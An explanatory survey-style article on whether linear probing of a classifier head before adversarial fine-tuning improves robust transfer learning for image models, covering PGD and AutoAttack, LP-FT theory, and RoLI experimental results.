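# Linear probing before adversarial fine-tuning in robust transfer learning

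## Adversarial fine-tuning and the two-stage recipe

Adversarial fine-tuning adapts a pretrained image classifier to a new task while making it resistant to adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person barely notices, but enough to make the classifier misclassify them. It combines two older techniques. Transfer learning takes a network trained on a large collection of images and continues training it on a smaller collection. Adversarial training trains a network on adversarial examples so that it learns to classify them correctly too.

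A new task brings new classes, so the network needs a new final layer, which is usually initialized randomly. Linear probing means training only this layer while the rest of the network stays fixed. Some researchers use a two-stage recipe of linear probing followed by adversarial fine-tuning.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Take a classifier $g$ that gives each class $k$ a score $g_k$ and picks the highest, and an image $x$ that it correctly places in class $c$. For Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, an adversarial example is any valid image $z$ for which

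$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c \quad \text{and} \quad d(x,z) \le \varepsilon .$$

Here $d$ is a distance and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Work on robust fine-tuning mostly uses the $\ell_\infty$ distance, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. The two usual budgets are 8/255 and 4/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale these to lie between 0 and 1, so a budget of 8/255 lets every value move up or down by at most 8 levels, and 4/255 by at most 4.

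Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a named attack has altered them within a stated perturbation budget. The choice of attack matters because a weak attack fails to find some adversarial examples, which makes the model look more robust than it is.

### Training against the worst case

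Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put adversarial training in the form that most later work adopted:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $(x,y)$ is an image and its label drawn from the data $D$, $\delta$ is the change to the image, and $L$ is the loss, which grows as the prediction gets worse. The inner problem, the attack, is to find the allowed change that raises the loss most, and the outer problem, training, is to find weights that keep that worst loss low. If the worst loss for an image were low, no allowed change could fool the model on it. But nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so training relies on an approximation.

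The usual approximation is projected gradient descent, or PGD. For one image it works as follows:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Hold the weights fixed and compute how the loss would change with each pixel value.
3. Move every pixel value by a small fixed step $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from the original, or outside the valid range.
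5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times and keep the final image.

Each round computes $x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$, where $\Pi$ pulls the result back as in step 4. The number in a name like PGD-7 is the number of rounds. In *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023) trained with PGD-7, a budget of 8/255 and a step of 2/255. At those settings, a pixel value that moves in the same direction every round reaches its limit after four rounds, leaving three more in which other values can still change direction.

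The network then takes an ordinary training step on the altered images instead of the originals. The attack on the next batch uses the updated weights, so each attack targets the current model, including its final layer.

Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that PGD is good enough for this. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that other attacks using only gradients would not do much better. Croce and Hein later showed that PGD can still fail badly as a test of robustness, partly because its step size is fixed. Their variant, Auto-PGD (APGD), starts with a large step. Whenever progress stalls, it halves the step and resumes from the most damaging image found so far.

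AutoAttack, from the same paper, combines two versions of APGD with FAB, which searches for the smallest change that flips the decision, and Square Attack, which needs no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models in 2020, robust accuracy was more than 10% below the reported figure for 13 of them. AutoAttack remains a popular benchmark, according to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026).

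AutoAttack is slow, though. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues, 2025), testing a model at a range of perturbation budgets took at least four hours with AutoAttack, compared with five minutes or less with APGD, so many of the figures in this field come from PGD or APGD alone.

### Backbone, head and probes

An image classifier has two parts, a backbone and a head. The backbone $h$ turns an image into a feature vector, a list of numbers that summarises what the image contains. The head is a single linear layer, with weights $W$ and bias $b$, that turns those features into one score per class, so the whole model computes $f(x) = W h(x) + b$. The head is much smaller than the backbone. ViT-B, a widely used vision transformer, produces 768 features per image, so a head for 257 classes has just under 200,000 weights, while the backbone has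 more than 80 million.

A standard backbone is pretrained without adversarial examples. Most classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, are standard, as is CLIP, a family of models trained to match images with their captions. A robust backbone is pretrained with adversarial training. Hua and colleagues used robust backbones pretrained on ImageNet with PGD-3 at a budget of 4/255, half the budget they then used on the new tasks.

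Linear probing updates the head parameters $W$ and $b$ and leaves the backbone frozen. Training on clean images produces a standard probe, while training on adversarial images produces a robust probe, which takes much more computation. The frozen backbone always gives the same features for the same clean image, so in principle one can compute them once and reuse them for a standard probe. For a robust probe, the attack has to run through the entire network down to the pixels, and it has to run again each time the head changes.

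### The three procedures

The simplest procedure is end-to-end adversarial fine-tuning from a random head:

1. Attach a head with random weights to the pretrained backbone.
2. Take a batch of training images and attack the whole current model to produce adversarial versions within the budget $\varepsilon$.
3. Update all the weights, in backbone and head alike, to lower the loss on those versions.
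4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 to the end of training.

The two-stage recipe with a standard probe puts a cheap stage in front:

1. Attach a head with random weights and freeze the backbone.
2. Train the head on clean images.
3. Unfreeze the backbone.
4. Carry out adversarial fine-tuning of all the weights at budget $\varepsilon$, starting from the trained head.

With a robust probe, the attacks begin in the first stage:

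1. Attach a head with random weights and freeze the backbone.
2. For each batch, attack the whole model at budget $\varepsilon$, then update only the head on the resulting images.
3. Unfreeze the backbone.
4. Carry out adversarial fine-tuning of all the weights at budget $\varepsilon$, starting from the trained head.

Hua and colleagues proposed the robust-probe version, called Robust Linear Initialization (RoLI). They call the standard-probe start StdLI and the random start RanLI. Their second stage updates all the weights in its plain form, but it can also train only a small set, such as modules added to the backbone.

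All three procedures end by minimising the same objective over the same weights, but they differ in the state of the head when the backbone starts to train. With a random head, the backbone first adjusts to images perturbed to cause errors in scores that are not yet meaningful, whereas a probed head's scores already carry some information about the new classes. Both two-stage versions use the full attack budget from the first step of the second stage instead of increasing it gradually.

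Most of the relevant measurements come from two groups whose settings differ somewhat, so small differences between their figures mean little. Hua and colleagues fine-tuned for 20 to 60 epochs (passes through the training data) depending on the dataset, kept the epoch that did best on validation images, and tested mainly with PGD-10 at 8/255. Ngnawé and colleagues trained for 50 epochs, used APGD with 7 rounds in training and 10 in testing, ran everything at both 4/255 and 8/255, and reported the final epoch. They call their baseline, end-to-end adversarial fine-tuning at a constant budget, RFT-fix.

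### The downstream datasets

Most experiments use small datasets because pretraining should help most there. Four of the five small datasets are fine-grained, meaning their classes are very similar, such as dog breeds or variants of one airliner.

| Dataset | Images of | Classes | Training images | Per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | Everyday objects | 257 | 14,649 | 57 |
| CUB-200 | Bird species | 200 | 5,994 | about 30 |
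| Stanford Dogs | Dog breeds | 120 | 12,000 | 100 |
| Stanford Cars | Car models | 196 | 8,144 | about 42 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | Aircraft variants | 100 | about 3,330 | 33 or 34 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny pictures of objects | 10 | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny pictures of objects | 100 | 50,000 | 500 |

Caltech256 has 257 classes because, according to Caltech, it includes a background clutter category as well as 256 object categories. Its training count is the size of a split that Hua and colleagues drew at random. They also held back 600 of the CUB-200 training images and 1,200 of the Stanford Dogs ones for validation. *Fine-Grained Visual Classification of Aircraft* (Maji, Rahtu and colleagues, 2013) divides its 10,000 photographs equally between training, validation and testing, so FGVC-Aircraft has the smallest of the training sets. The figures for Stanford Cars come from TensorFlow's dataset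 catalogue.

The CIFAR sets serve as larger comparisons. Their images are only 32 by 32 pixels (Krizhevsky), so Hua and colleagues enlarged them inside the model to fit their backbones. The attacker therefore changes the original small image, and the attack budget applies to that image.

Khosla, Jayadevaprakash and colleagues downloaded the images in Stanford Dogs from ImageNet (*Novel Dataset for Fine-Grained Image Categorization*). A backbone pretrained on ImageNet may therefore have been trained on the same photographs and breed labels, including those in the test set. A new head on such a backbone has less to learn than the size of the dataset suggests. CUB-200 has a milder version of this problem. Caltech warns that some of its images also appear in ImageNet and advises caution with networks pretrained there. High accuracy on either dataset, especially Dogs, is weaker evidence of successful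 transfer than high accuracy on Cars or Aircraft.

### The open question about standard backbones

Ngnawé and colleagues point out that nearly all the widely used pretrained models in public repositories are standard ones. In *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, Heuillet, Bhagwatkar and colleagues (2025) benchmarked robust fine-tuning on 40 pretrained backbones, only five of which were robust. They found no robust backbones among small architectures, which fit on low-power devices. Much of the shortage is due to the computation that robust pretraining requires. Each PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network, so even a three-step attack roughly quadruples the computation for pretraining, on datasets that are already large. Anyone who wants a particular architecture, or a model trained on captions or specialised images, will usually have to start from a standard backbone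 and add robustness afterwards.

The question is whether training the head first improves adversarial fine-tuning from a standard backbone and protects the pretrained features. Hua and colleagues tested the two-stage recipe only on robust backbones, while Ngnawé and colleagues worked mainly with standard backbones but always started from a random head. Three competing explanations of what goes wrong imply different results for the recipe. One is that the random head's early errors distort good features, in which case probing first should help. Hua and colleagues hold that the backbone must already be robust, because a probe can pass on only the robustness that the features have. Ngnawé and colleagues attribute the problem to the timing of the attack, which reaches full strength before the model has adapted to the new task.

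## The case for probing first: a random head distorts pretrained features

The idea that a random head damages the backbone comes from research on fine-tuning without adversarial attacks. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) studied why fine-tuning a whole network can do worse than linear probing. Fine-tuning is usually more accurate on in-distribution test images, which come from the same source as the training images, but they found that it is often less accurate on out-of-distribution images, such as photographs when the training images were sketches.

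They argue that the random head causes feature distortion, in which fine-tuning changes the pretrained features and loses information useful beyond the training examples. Their remedy, LP-FT, trains the head on clean images before fine-tuning all the weights. The two-stage recipe adds attacks to the second stage of LP-FT or, in RoLI, to both stages.

### Why the head's errors move the backbone

Kumar and colleagues worked with a model simple enough to analyse. The backbone is a matrix $B$ that turns an input $x$ of $d$ numbers into $k$ features, $Bx$. The head is a list of $k$ weights, $v$, and the model's output is the single number $v^\top Bx$. Training minimises the squared error over the examples $(x_i, y_i)$:

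$$L(v,B)=\sum_i r_i^2, \qquad r_i = v^\top B x_i - y_i .$$

Raising the entry of $B$ in row $j$ and column $l$ by a small amount raises the output for $x_i$ by that amount times $v_j x_{i,l}$. The chain rule then gives the gradient for the whole matrix:

$$\nabla_B L = 2\sum_i r_i\, v\, x_i^\top .$$

Every term in the gradient contains an error $r_i$, so if the head already fits the training data, the gradient is zero and the backbone does not change. A random head usually makes large errors, which tend to produce a large gradient, so the backbone starts to change before the head has learned anything about the task.

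The formula also shows which features change. For any input $u$, a training step of size $\eta$ changes the features $Bu$ by

$$-2\eta \sum_i r_i\,(x_i^\top u)\, v .$$

If $u$ is at right angles to every training example, each $x_i^\top u$ is zero and training never changes the features of $u$. Training changes features only for the part of an input that lies in the span of the training examples, meaning the part that can be written as a weighted sum of them. The training examples span fewer dimensions than the input has. As an illustration, the paper uses 10,000 input dimensions, 5,000 directions spanned by the training data and 100 features.

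This is a problem because one head has to work with both the features that changed and those that did not. For example, suppose the input has two coordinates, the correct output is $1.2x_1 + 1.6x_2$, and all the training examples lie along the $x_1$ axis. Pretraining has found the ideal feature, $0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2$, so the correct head weight is 2.

Linear probing finds the head weight that fits the training examples, 2, and this makes the model correct everywhere. Fine-tuning from a head weight of 0 changes both the head and the feature. With very small steps, it ends at a head weight of about 1.02 and a feature of about $1.18x_1 + 0.8x_2$. The model fits the training data just as well, because its coefficient on $x_1$ is 1.02 times 1.18, or about 1.2. But along $x_2$ the output is only $0.81x_2$, about half the correct value. The head weight stopped growing before it reached 2 because the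 change in the feature had already allowed the model to fit the training data.

### What the theorem assumes and proves

The general result of Kumar and colleagues rests on these assumptions:

- The correct output really is linear, $v_\star^\top B_\star x$, and the pretrained $B_0$ is within a distance $\rho$ of the ideal $B_\star$, ignoring rotations.
- The training examples leave more than $k$ input directions uncovered.
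- Out-of-distribution inputs vary in every direction, including the uncovered ones.
- Every combination of the pretrained features depends at least partly on uncovered directions.
- Training takes vanishingly small steps.

Under these conditions, the out-of-distribution error of fine-tuning at every time $t$ satisfies

$$\sqrt{L_{\text{ood}}(t)} \ge \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta_{\max}(R_0,S^\perp)}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\|w_\star\|)}{(1+\|w_\star\|)^2}-\rho\right).$$

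Here $w_\star = B_\star^\top v_\star$ is the correct model as a single vector, and $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$ measures how much the out-of-distribution inputs vary in the direction where they vary least. The cosine measures how much the pretrained features ($R_0$) depend on the uncovered directions ($S^\perp$). The term $\varphi^2 = |(v_0^\top v_\star)^2-(v_\star^\top v_\star)^2|$ measures how badly the starting head $v_0$ is aligned with the correct head $v_\star$, and it is usually large for a random or zero head.

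The proof relies on the head and the backbone changing in step. To predict correctly in the uncovered directions, where the features never change, the head must move close to $v_\star$. But if it moves that far, the features in the covered directions must also change a lot, and the model makes errors there instead. The bound holds throughout training, so stopping early does not avoid the problem.

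The theorem gives only limited support for LP-FT. If the pretrained features are poor, $\rho$ is large and the right-hand side is negative, so the bound is trivial. And a lower bound on the error from a badly aligned head does not guarantee a low error from a well-aligned one. Kumar and colleagues proved such a guarantee only for perfect pretrained features. In that case the probed head makes every $r_i$ zero, so fine-tuning changes nothing and the out-of-distribution error is zero, but linear probing alone would have done equally well. They could not prove an upper bound for imperfect features, the case of practical interest, so the argument for LP-FT there rests on experiments.

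### The 2022 experiments

Kumar and colleagues compared the three methods on ten distribution shifts, all with standard backbones. They used a CLIP vision transformer for ImageNet and four of its variants, and ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with several kinds of pretraining for the rest. Outside ImageNet, they tried six learning rates for fine-tuning and for LP-FT, chose among them using in-distribution validation images, and averaged three runs.

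The shifts vary a lot in size. CIFAR-10.1 is a close replica of the CIFAR-10 test set, while STL has similar classes from another collection. Living-17 and Entity-30 use different subtypes for training and testing, such as black bears for training and brown bears for testing. In DomainNet, models train on sketches and are tested on photographs, paintings and clip art. In FMoW, they train on satellite images of North America and are tested on images of Africa and Europe. The table gives clean accuracy in percent, with out-of-distribution results marked OOD.

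| Training data → OOD test data | Fine-tuning | Linear probing | LP-FT | Fine-tuning, OOD | Linear probing, OOD | LP-FT, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → STL | 97.3 | 91.8 | 97.5 | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10.1 | 97.3 | 91.8 | 97.5 | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
| Entity-30 | 93.6 | 90.6 | 93.7 | 60.7 | 63.2 | 62.3 |
| Living-17 | 97.1 | 96.5 | 97.8 | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| DomainNet | 84.5 | 89.4 | 91.6 | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
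| FMoW | 56.5 | 49.1 | 51.8 | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
| Average, including ImageNet | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |

On average, LP-FT gained nearly 10 points over fine-tuning out of distribution, but only 0.6 points in distribution. So even without attacks, probing first should help mostly on images unlike those in the training set.

Two further checks fit the theory. Choosing the learning rate and stopping point on out-of-distribution data raised fine-tuning only to 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probing. Feature quality also mattered, since fine-tuning beat linear probing on Living-17 both in distribution (96% against 92%) and out of distribution (71% against 66%) when the backbone was a weaker ResNet-50.

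Kumar and colleagues also measured feature change directly, as the average Euclidean distance between an image's features before and after training. The figures below are these distances multiplied by 100, for in-distribution validation images.

| Dataset | Fine-tuning | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.23 | 0.07 |
| Entity-30 | 3.05 | 0.03 |
| Living-17 | 1.88 | 0.11 |
| DomainNet | 207.6 | 0.19 |
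| FMoW | 4.87 | 0.57 |

Features moved about 9 times less with LP-FT than with fine-tuning alone on FMoW and about 1,000 times less on DomainNet, with the other datasets in between. As the theory predicts, fine-tuning generally moved in-distribution features more than out-of-distribution ones (1.88 against 1.67 on Living-17). The exception was FMoW, where out-of-distribution features moved more (5.62 against 4.87).

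These ratios probably overstate the head's own effect, because each method used its own best learning rate and LP-FT's tended to be smaller, which reduces feature movement regardless of the head. Other ways of protecting the backbone also recovered part of the benefit. On Living-17, fine-tuning scored 77.7% out of distribution in this comparison. Using a learning rate ten times larger for the head gave 80.4%, and penalizing movement away from the pretrained weights gave 80.0%. LP-FT still scored higher, at 82.6%.

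### A good probe can still rely on the wrong features

LP-FT keeps the model close to the probe's solution, which helps only if that solution is good. In *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation Using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023) studied what happens when it is not. The simplicity bias in the title is the tendency of neural networks to rely on simple features even when more complex ones would generalise better.

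To measure it, they joined each CIFAR-10 picture to a handwritten digit. The picture determined the label, but the digit matched the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of training examples, so a model could score well using only the digit. They then tested on STL pictures with random digits, where that shortcut fails. They used a standard ResNet-50 backbone. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Digit matches label in training | Linear probing | Fine-tuning | LP-FT |
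|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 79.1 | 60.2 | 84.2 |
| 99% | 78.6 | 36.3 | 78.1 |
| 100% | 77.0 | 27.0 | 75.5 |

Models fine-tuned from a random head relied on the digit shortcut by far the most, which supports probing first. But when the digit predicted the label almost perfectly, the second stage of LP-FT made the model slightly worse than the probe it started from. Trivedi and colleagues argue that if the probe already gets a low loss from simple features, little training signal remains for fine-tuning to add complex ones.

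Three variants make the probe's task harder. Virtual adversarial training (VAT) penalises the head when a small worst-case change to the features changes its predictions. Uncertainty-driven perturbations (UDP) shift the features to make the head's predictions as uncertain as possible. The third variant trains several sparse heads together and averages them. The perturbations apply to the features, not the pixels, so these heads are not robust probes, and training them never requires an attack through the backbone.

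With random digits, the harder probes improved LP-FT by at least 2 points. Using UDP only during fine-tuning was up to 4 points worse than using it during probing. On real datasets the gains were uneven. On CIFAR-10, VAT raised in-distribution accuracy after fine-tuning from 94.4% to 96.1%, and accuracy on corrupted images, such as those with noise or blur, from 69.2% to 74.4%. On Living-17, the variants performed about the same as plain LP-FT.

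Trivedi and colleagues also attacked their models with PGD-10, so their study is the most relevant of these to the question about standard backbones. The paper gives the budget as 2/225, presumably a typo for 2/255, which is half the smaller of the two usual budgets. The table shows robust accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Linear probing | Fine-tuning | LP-FT | LP-FT with VAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
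| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 2.31 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| DomainNet | 17.68 | 41.64 | 19.27 | 19.42 |
| Living-17 | 23.50 | 15.63 | 21.35 | 22.24 |

Probing first lowered robust accuracy on two of the three datasets. On DomainNet, fine-tuning from a random head beat LP-FT by more than 20 points under attack, even though its clean accuracy was lower (76.1% against 89.9%). I would not read much into the direction of these differences, because none of the models trained on adversarial images and the learning rates differed enormously (on DomainNet, 0.0003 for fine-tuning and 0.0000003 for LP-FT). But the results do show that preserving pretrained features does not always make a model more resistant to attacks.

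### How much probing is enough

Later theory replaced the linear model with real networks and classification losses. In *How to prepare your task head for finetuning*, Ren, Bae and colleagues (2023) use a vector $e_i$ to measure the gap between the correct label of image $i$ and the model's predicted probabilities. Its entry for the correct class is 1 minus the predicted probability, and its entry for each other class is minus the predicted probability. They show, with some approximations, that the average distance the features move during fine-tuning is at most a constant times the average length of $e_i$ when fine-tuning begins. The vector $e_i$ is the counterpart of $r_i$ in the linear model, and its average length shrinks as the probe improves.

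Ren and colleagues disagree with Kumar and colleagues about whether it is always better for pretrained features to change less during fine-tuning. Features that do not suit the new task need to change, and a fully trained head can leave too little error to change them. Ren and colleagues tested this on ten combinations of standard backbone and new task, nine with images and one with molecules, measuring ordinary in-distribution performance. Probing for 200 epochs before fine-tuning gave a worse result than no probing in six of the ten. The largest loss was for a backbone pretrained on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned to recognise flowers, which reached 60.7% accuracy without probing and 44.0% after the 200-epoch probe. Stopping the probe when it gave the best result on validation data beat both no probing and the 200-epoch probe in all ten cases, reaching 63.7% on the flower task, though several of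 the gains were well under a point.

Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, found that the size of the head's weights matters as well as its errors. They used the neural tangent kernel, which approximates training by assuming that the outputs respond linearly to small changes in the weights. With $h$ for the backbone and $W_0$ for the head's weights when fine-tuning begins, the features of an image $x$ change by roughly

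$$h_{\text{after}}(x)-h_0(x) \approx \eta\sum_i K(x,x_i)\,W_0^\top e_i ,$$

where $K(x,x_i)$ measures how much training on image $i$ affects the features of $x$. For a linear backbone this recovers the earlier result that features outside the training span never change.

A larger head can correct the class scores with less change to the features, because the head weights enter this formula once and the corresponding formula for the class scores twice. Probing makes the head much larger. On one small language dataset, it raised the head's norm (the overall size of its weights) from 0.95 to 24.8, whereas ordinary fine-tuning left it at 0.96. When Tomihari and Sato rescaled the head before fine-tuning, larger heads almost always led to smaller feature changes. Their experiments used RoBERTa, a language model, and their analysis covers only one epoch of fine-tuning, so their results are indirect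 evidence about image models trained for 50 epochs.

### When a random head does little harm

A random head does not always distort the features much. *Optimal Representation Size* (2026) notes that when a new head starts with small weights, most of the adaptation can happen in the head while the backbone changes relatively little. The theorem covers even a head that starts at zero, but Kumar and colleagues fixed the scale of the features by assumption, which can account for the apparent conflict. If the pretrained feature in the two-coordinate example is multiplied by ten, the correct head weight falls from 2 to 0.2. Fine-tuning from zero then ends within 0.1% of the correct output along $x_2$, because a small change in the head is enough to fit the data.

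*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) reaches the related conclusion that the initial relative scale of the layers helps determine whether a network reuses its features, refines them or does both. The damage a random head does therefore depends on the backbone and the initialization, so a result for one architecture may not carry over to another.

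### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent tests of LP-FT have had mixed results. *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) reports that LP-FT consistently beat the other methods tested and reduced feature distortion. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model without pooling their data, and each can then fine-tune its own copy. By contrast, *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) reports that LP-FT was generally ineffective for large pretrained vision transformers. With little training data, updating the full model often reduced performance even after probing.

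*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) challenges the theory most directly. In its model, pretraining has already found all but one of the features that the new task needs, and fine-tuning has to learn the last one. A linear probe cannot add the missing feature, so it compensates by giving the existing features the wrong weights. Once fine-tuning starts to learn the new feature, those weights have to change again and the old features change with them, so probing first only delays the distortion.

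They checked this in simulations with 20 existing features, 500 input dimensions and 4,000 training examples. To measure distortion, they refitted the head to the pretraining task and recorded the remaining error, which shows whether the information is still there, not just whether the features have moved. LP-FT did well in the early epochs and then deteriorated. It still generalised better than full fine-tuning but ended with comparable distortion. Training the head much faster than the backbone throughout caused almost no distortion and still learned the new feature, but took many more epochs.

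The simulated network is tiny, but the situation may resemble adversarial fine-tuning from a standard backbone. If the backbone lacks robust features, fine-tuning has to learn them, and a head fitted to the old features will soon become unsuitable.

### The loss contains no attack

All of this theory describes training on fixed, unaltered examples. In the linear model, probing protects the backbone by making the errors $r_i$ small before the backbone starts to train, but a standard probe does this only for clean images. Adversarial fine-tuning then alters each image to raise the loss, which in the linear model changes both the size and the direction of the gradient on $B$. The errors can be large again at the first step, even with a well-trained head. The perturbations can also point in directions that the clean training images do not span, so the features in those directions need not stay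 fixed.

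## Probed heads against random heads in adversarial fine-tuning

The published comparisons of probed and random heads in adversarial fine-tuning all start from robust backbones, so they don't show how probing first affects a standard backbone. A robust backbone is also the easier case, because its features change little when an attack alters the image. A head that fits clean images therefore already fits many attacked ones, and the errors that push the backbone away from its pretrained state start out smaller.

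### An early version without labels

Researchers used LP-FT in adversarial training before anyone compared it with fine-tuning from a random head. Luo, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, used it in a method called DynACL++. They pretrained their backbone, a small convolutional network called ResNet-18, with adversarial contrastive learning. This method uses no labels and trains the network to produce similar features for different versions of the same image, including adversarial versions.

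Contrastive pretraining separates individual images, whereas the final task separates classes. To narrow that gap, they added a short extra stage to their pretraining method, DynACL:

1. Group the training images into clusters by their features, using the k-means algorithm, and treat each cluster as a class.
2. Freeze the backbone and train a head on clean images to predict the clusters, for 10 epochs.
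3. Unfreeze the backbone and adversarially fine-tune the whole network on the same clusters, for 25 epochs. The loss, called TRADES, combines the error on clean images with a penalty for predictions that change under attack.

They then froze the backbone again and trained a new head on clean images with the true labels, so the results measure the quality of the features. The table gives accuracy in percent, with robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

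| Dataset | Clean, DynACL | Clean, DynACL++ | Robust, DynACL | Robust, DynACL++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.41 | 79.81 | 45.04 | 46.46 |
| CIFAR-100 | 45.73 | 52.26 | 19.25 | 20.05 |
| STL-10 | 69.67 | 70.93 | 46.59 | 47.21 |

The extra linear probing stage raised robust accuracy by 0.6 to 1.4 points. The gain was larger for a weaker backbone pretrained with the older method ACL, where robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 37.62% to 43.24% and clean accuracy fell by 1.9 points.

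Luo and colleagues did not run the extra stage with a random head, so the gains may come from the clusters or from 25 more epochs of adversarial training. The benefit disappeared when they adversarially fine-tuned all the weights on the true labels. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was then 50.54% without the extra stage and 50.31% with it.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Adversarial Invariant Regularization*, call the same procedure LP-AFF. In their results too, linear probing before full adversarial fine-tuning made little difference on the CIFAR datasets, changing robust accuracy by at most about half a percentage point. On STL-10, it lowered robust accuracy from 45.64% to 41.84% for DynACL and from 48.10% to 44.09% for their own pretraining method.

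### Random head against robust probe on five datasets

Hua and colleagues compared the two kinds of head directly in experiments from 2023, published in 2024 at the computer vision conference CVPR. Their backbone was Swin-B, a vision transformer that applies attention within small windows of the image, robustly pretrained on ImageNet at 4/255. They fine-tuned all its weights with PGD-7 at 8/255, starting from either a random head or a robust probe.

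Each cell in the table gives the accuracy in percent with a random head, then with a robust probe. The PGD-10 tests used a budget of 8/255. The AutoAttack tests used 8/255 on the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 on the other three.

| Dataset | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.02 → 94.18 | 59.12 → 60.85 | 54.9 → 56.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.36 → 76.25 | 35.62 → 37.38 | 31.8 → 32.7 |
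| Caltech256 | 77.35 → 83.78 | 49.13 → 55.42 | 62.6 → 70.4 |
| CUB-200 | 70.83 → 74.28 | 31.55 → 32.03 | 49.7 → 52.1 |
| Stanford Dogs | 65.85 → 91.55 | 24.79 → 45.57 | 42.5 → 73.5 |
| Average | 76.28 → 84.01 | 40.04 → 46.25 | 48.3 → 57.0 |

The robust probe improved every result, but the gains varied widely. Robust accuracy under PGD-10 rose by less than half a percentage point on CUB-200 and by more than 20 points on Dogs.

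Hua and colleagues also tried three second-stage methods that leave most of the backbone fixed. Adapters are small trainable modules inserted into each layer. LoRA learns a low-rank correction, built from two much smaller matrices, to some of the attention weights. Bias tuning changes only the constants that the layers add to their outputs. The robust probe raised clean accuracy by 3.88 points and robust accuracy by 2.44, averaged over full fine-tuning and these three alternatives. The caption of the main results table swaps these two numbers, but the introduction gives them correctly, and the table's entries confirm this.

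The paper describes the two-stage result as a new state of the art. The two earlier methods in its comparison, TWINS-AT and AutoLoRa, reached average robust accuracies of 36.41% and 39.32% with ResNet-50. Swin-B reached 40.04% with a random head and no special method, so some of the two-stage result's lead over the earlier methods probably comes from the architecture.

### Robustness inherited from pretraining

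The idea for RoLI came from runs that stopped after linear probing. On Caltech256, a robust probe alone reached 54.47% robust accuracy, compared with 49.13% for end-to-end adversarial fine-tuning. Training a head cannot make the frozen features beneath it more robust, so Hua and colleagues tried to measure how much of the robustness came from pretraining.

They fine-tuned the same robust backbones on clean images only and then attacked them with PGD-10 at 8/255. Clean training should not add robustness, so they counted any robustness that remained as inherited. They credited the additional robustness seen with adversarial training to the fine-tuning. The table gives robust accuracy in percent for Swin-B.

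| Trained part | Caltech256, clean training | Caltech256, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, clean training | CIFAR-10, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 0.16 | 49.13 | 0.92 | 59.12 |
| Adapters and head | 3.90 | 52.73 | 4.26 | 55.70 |
| LoRA and head | 1.49 | 50.25 | 13.51 | 56.88 |
| Biases and head | 0.79 | 52.43 | 7.06 | 56.94 |
| Head only | 47.10 | 54.47 | 21.91 | 37.30 |

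On Caltech256, a head trained only on clean images still had 47.10% robust accuracy, almost as high as with end-to-end adversarial fine-tuning. By this measure, about 86% of the robust probe's robustness came from pretraining, compared with less than 1% for full fine-tuning. RoLI is meant to gain robustness from both pretraining and fine-tuning. It starts with a head that already makes good use of the inherited robustness, then trains the backbone to add more.

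Freezing the backbone limits accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the frozen features fit the new task less well. A standard probe reached 90.33% clean accuracy, compared with 98.66% for ordinary full fine-tuning, and the robust probe fell more than 20 points behind end-to-end adversarial fine-tuning.

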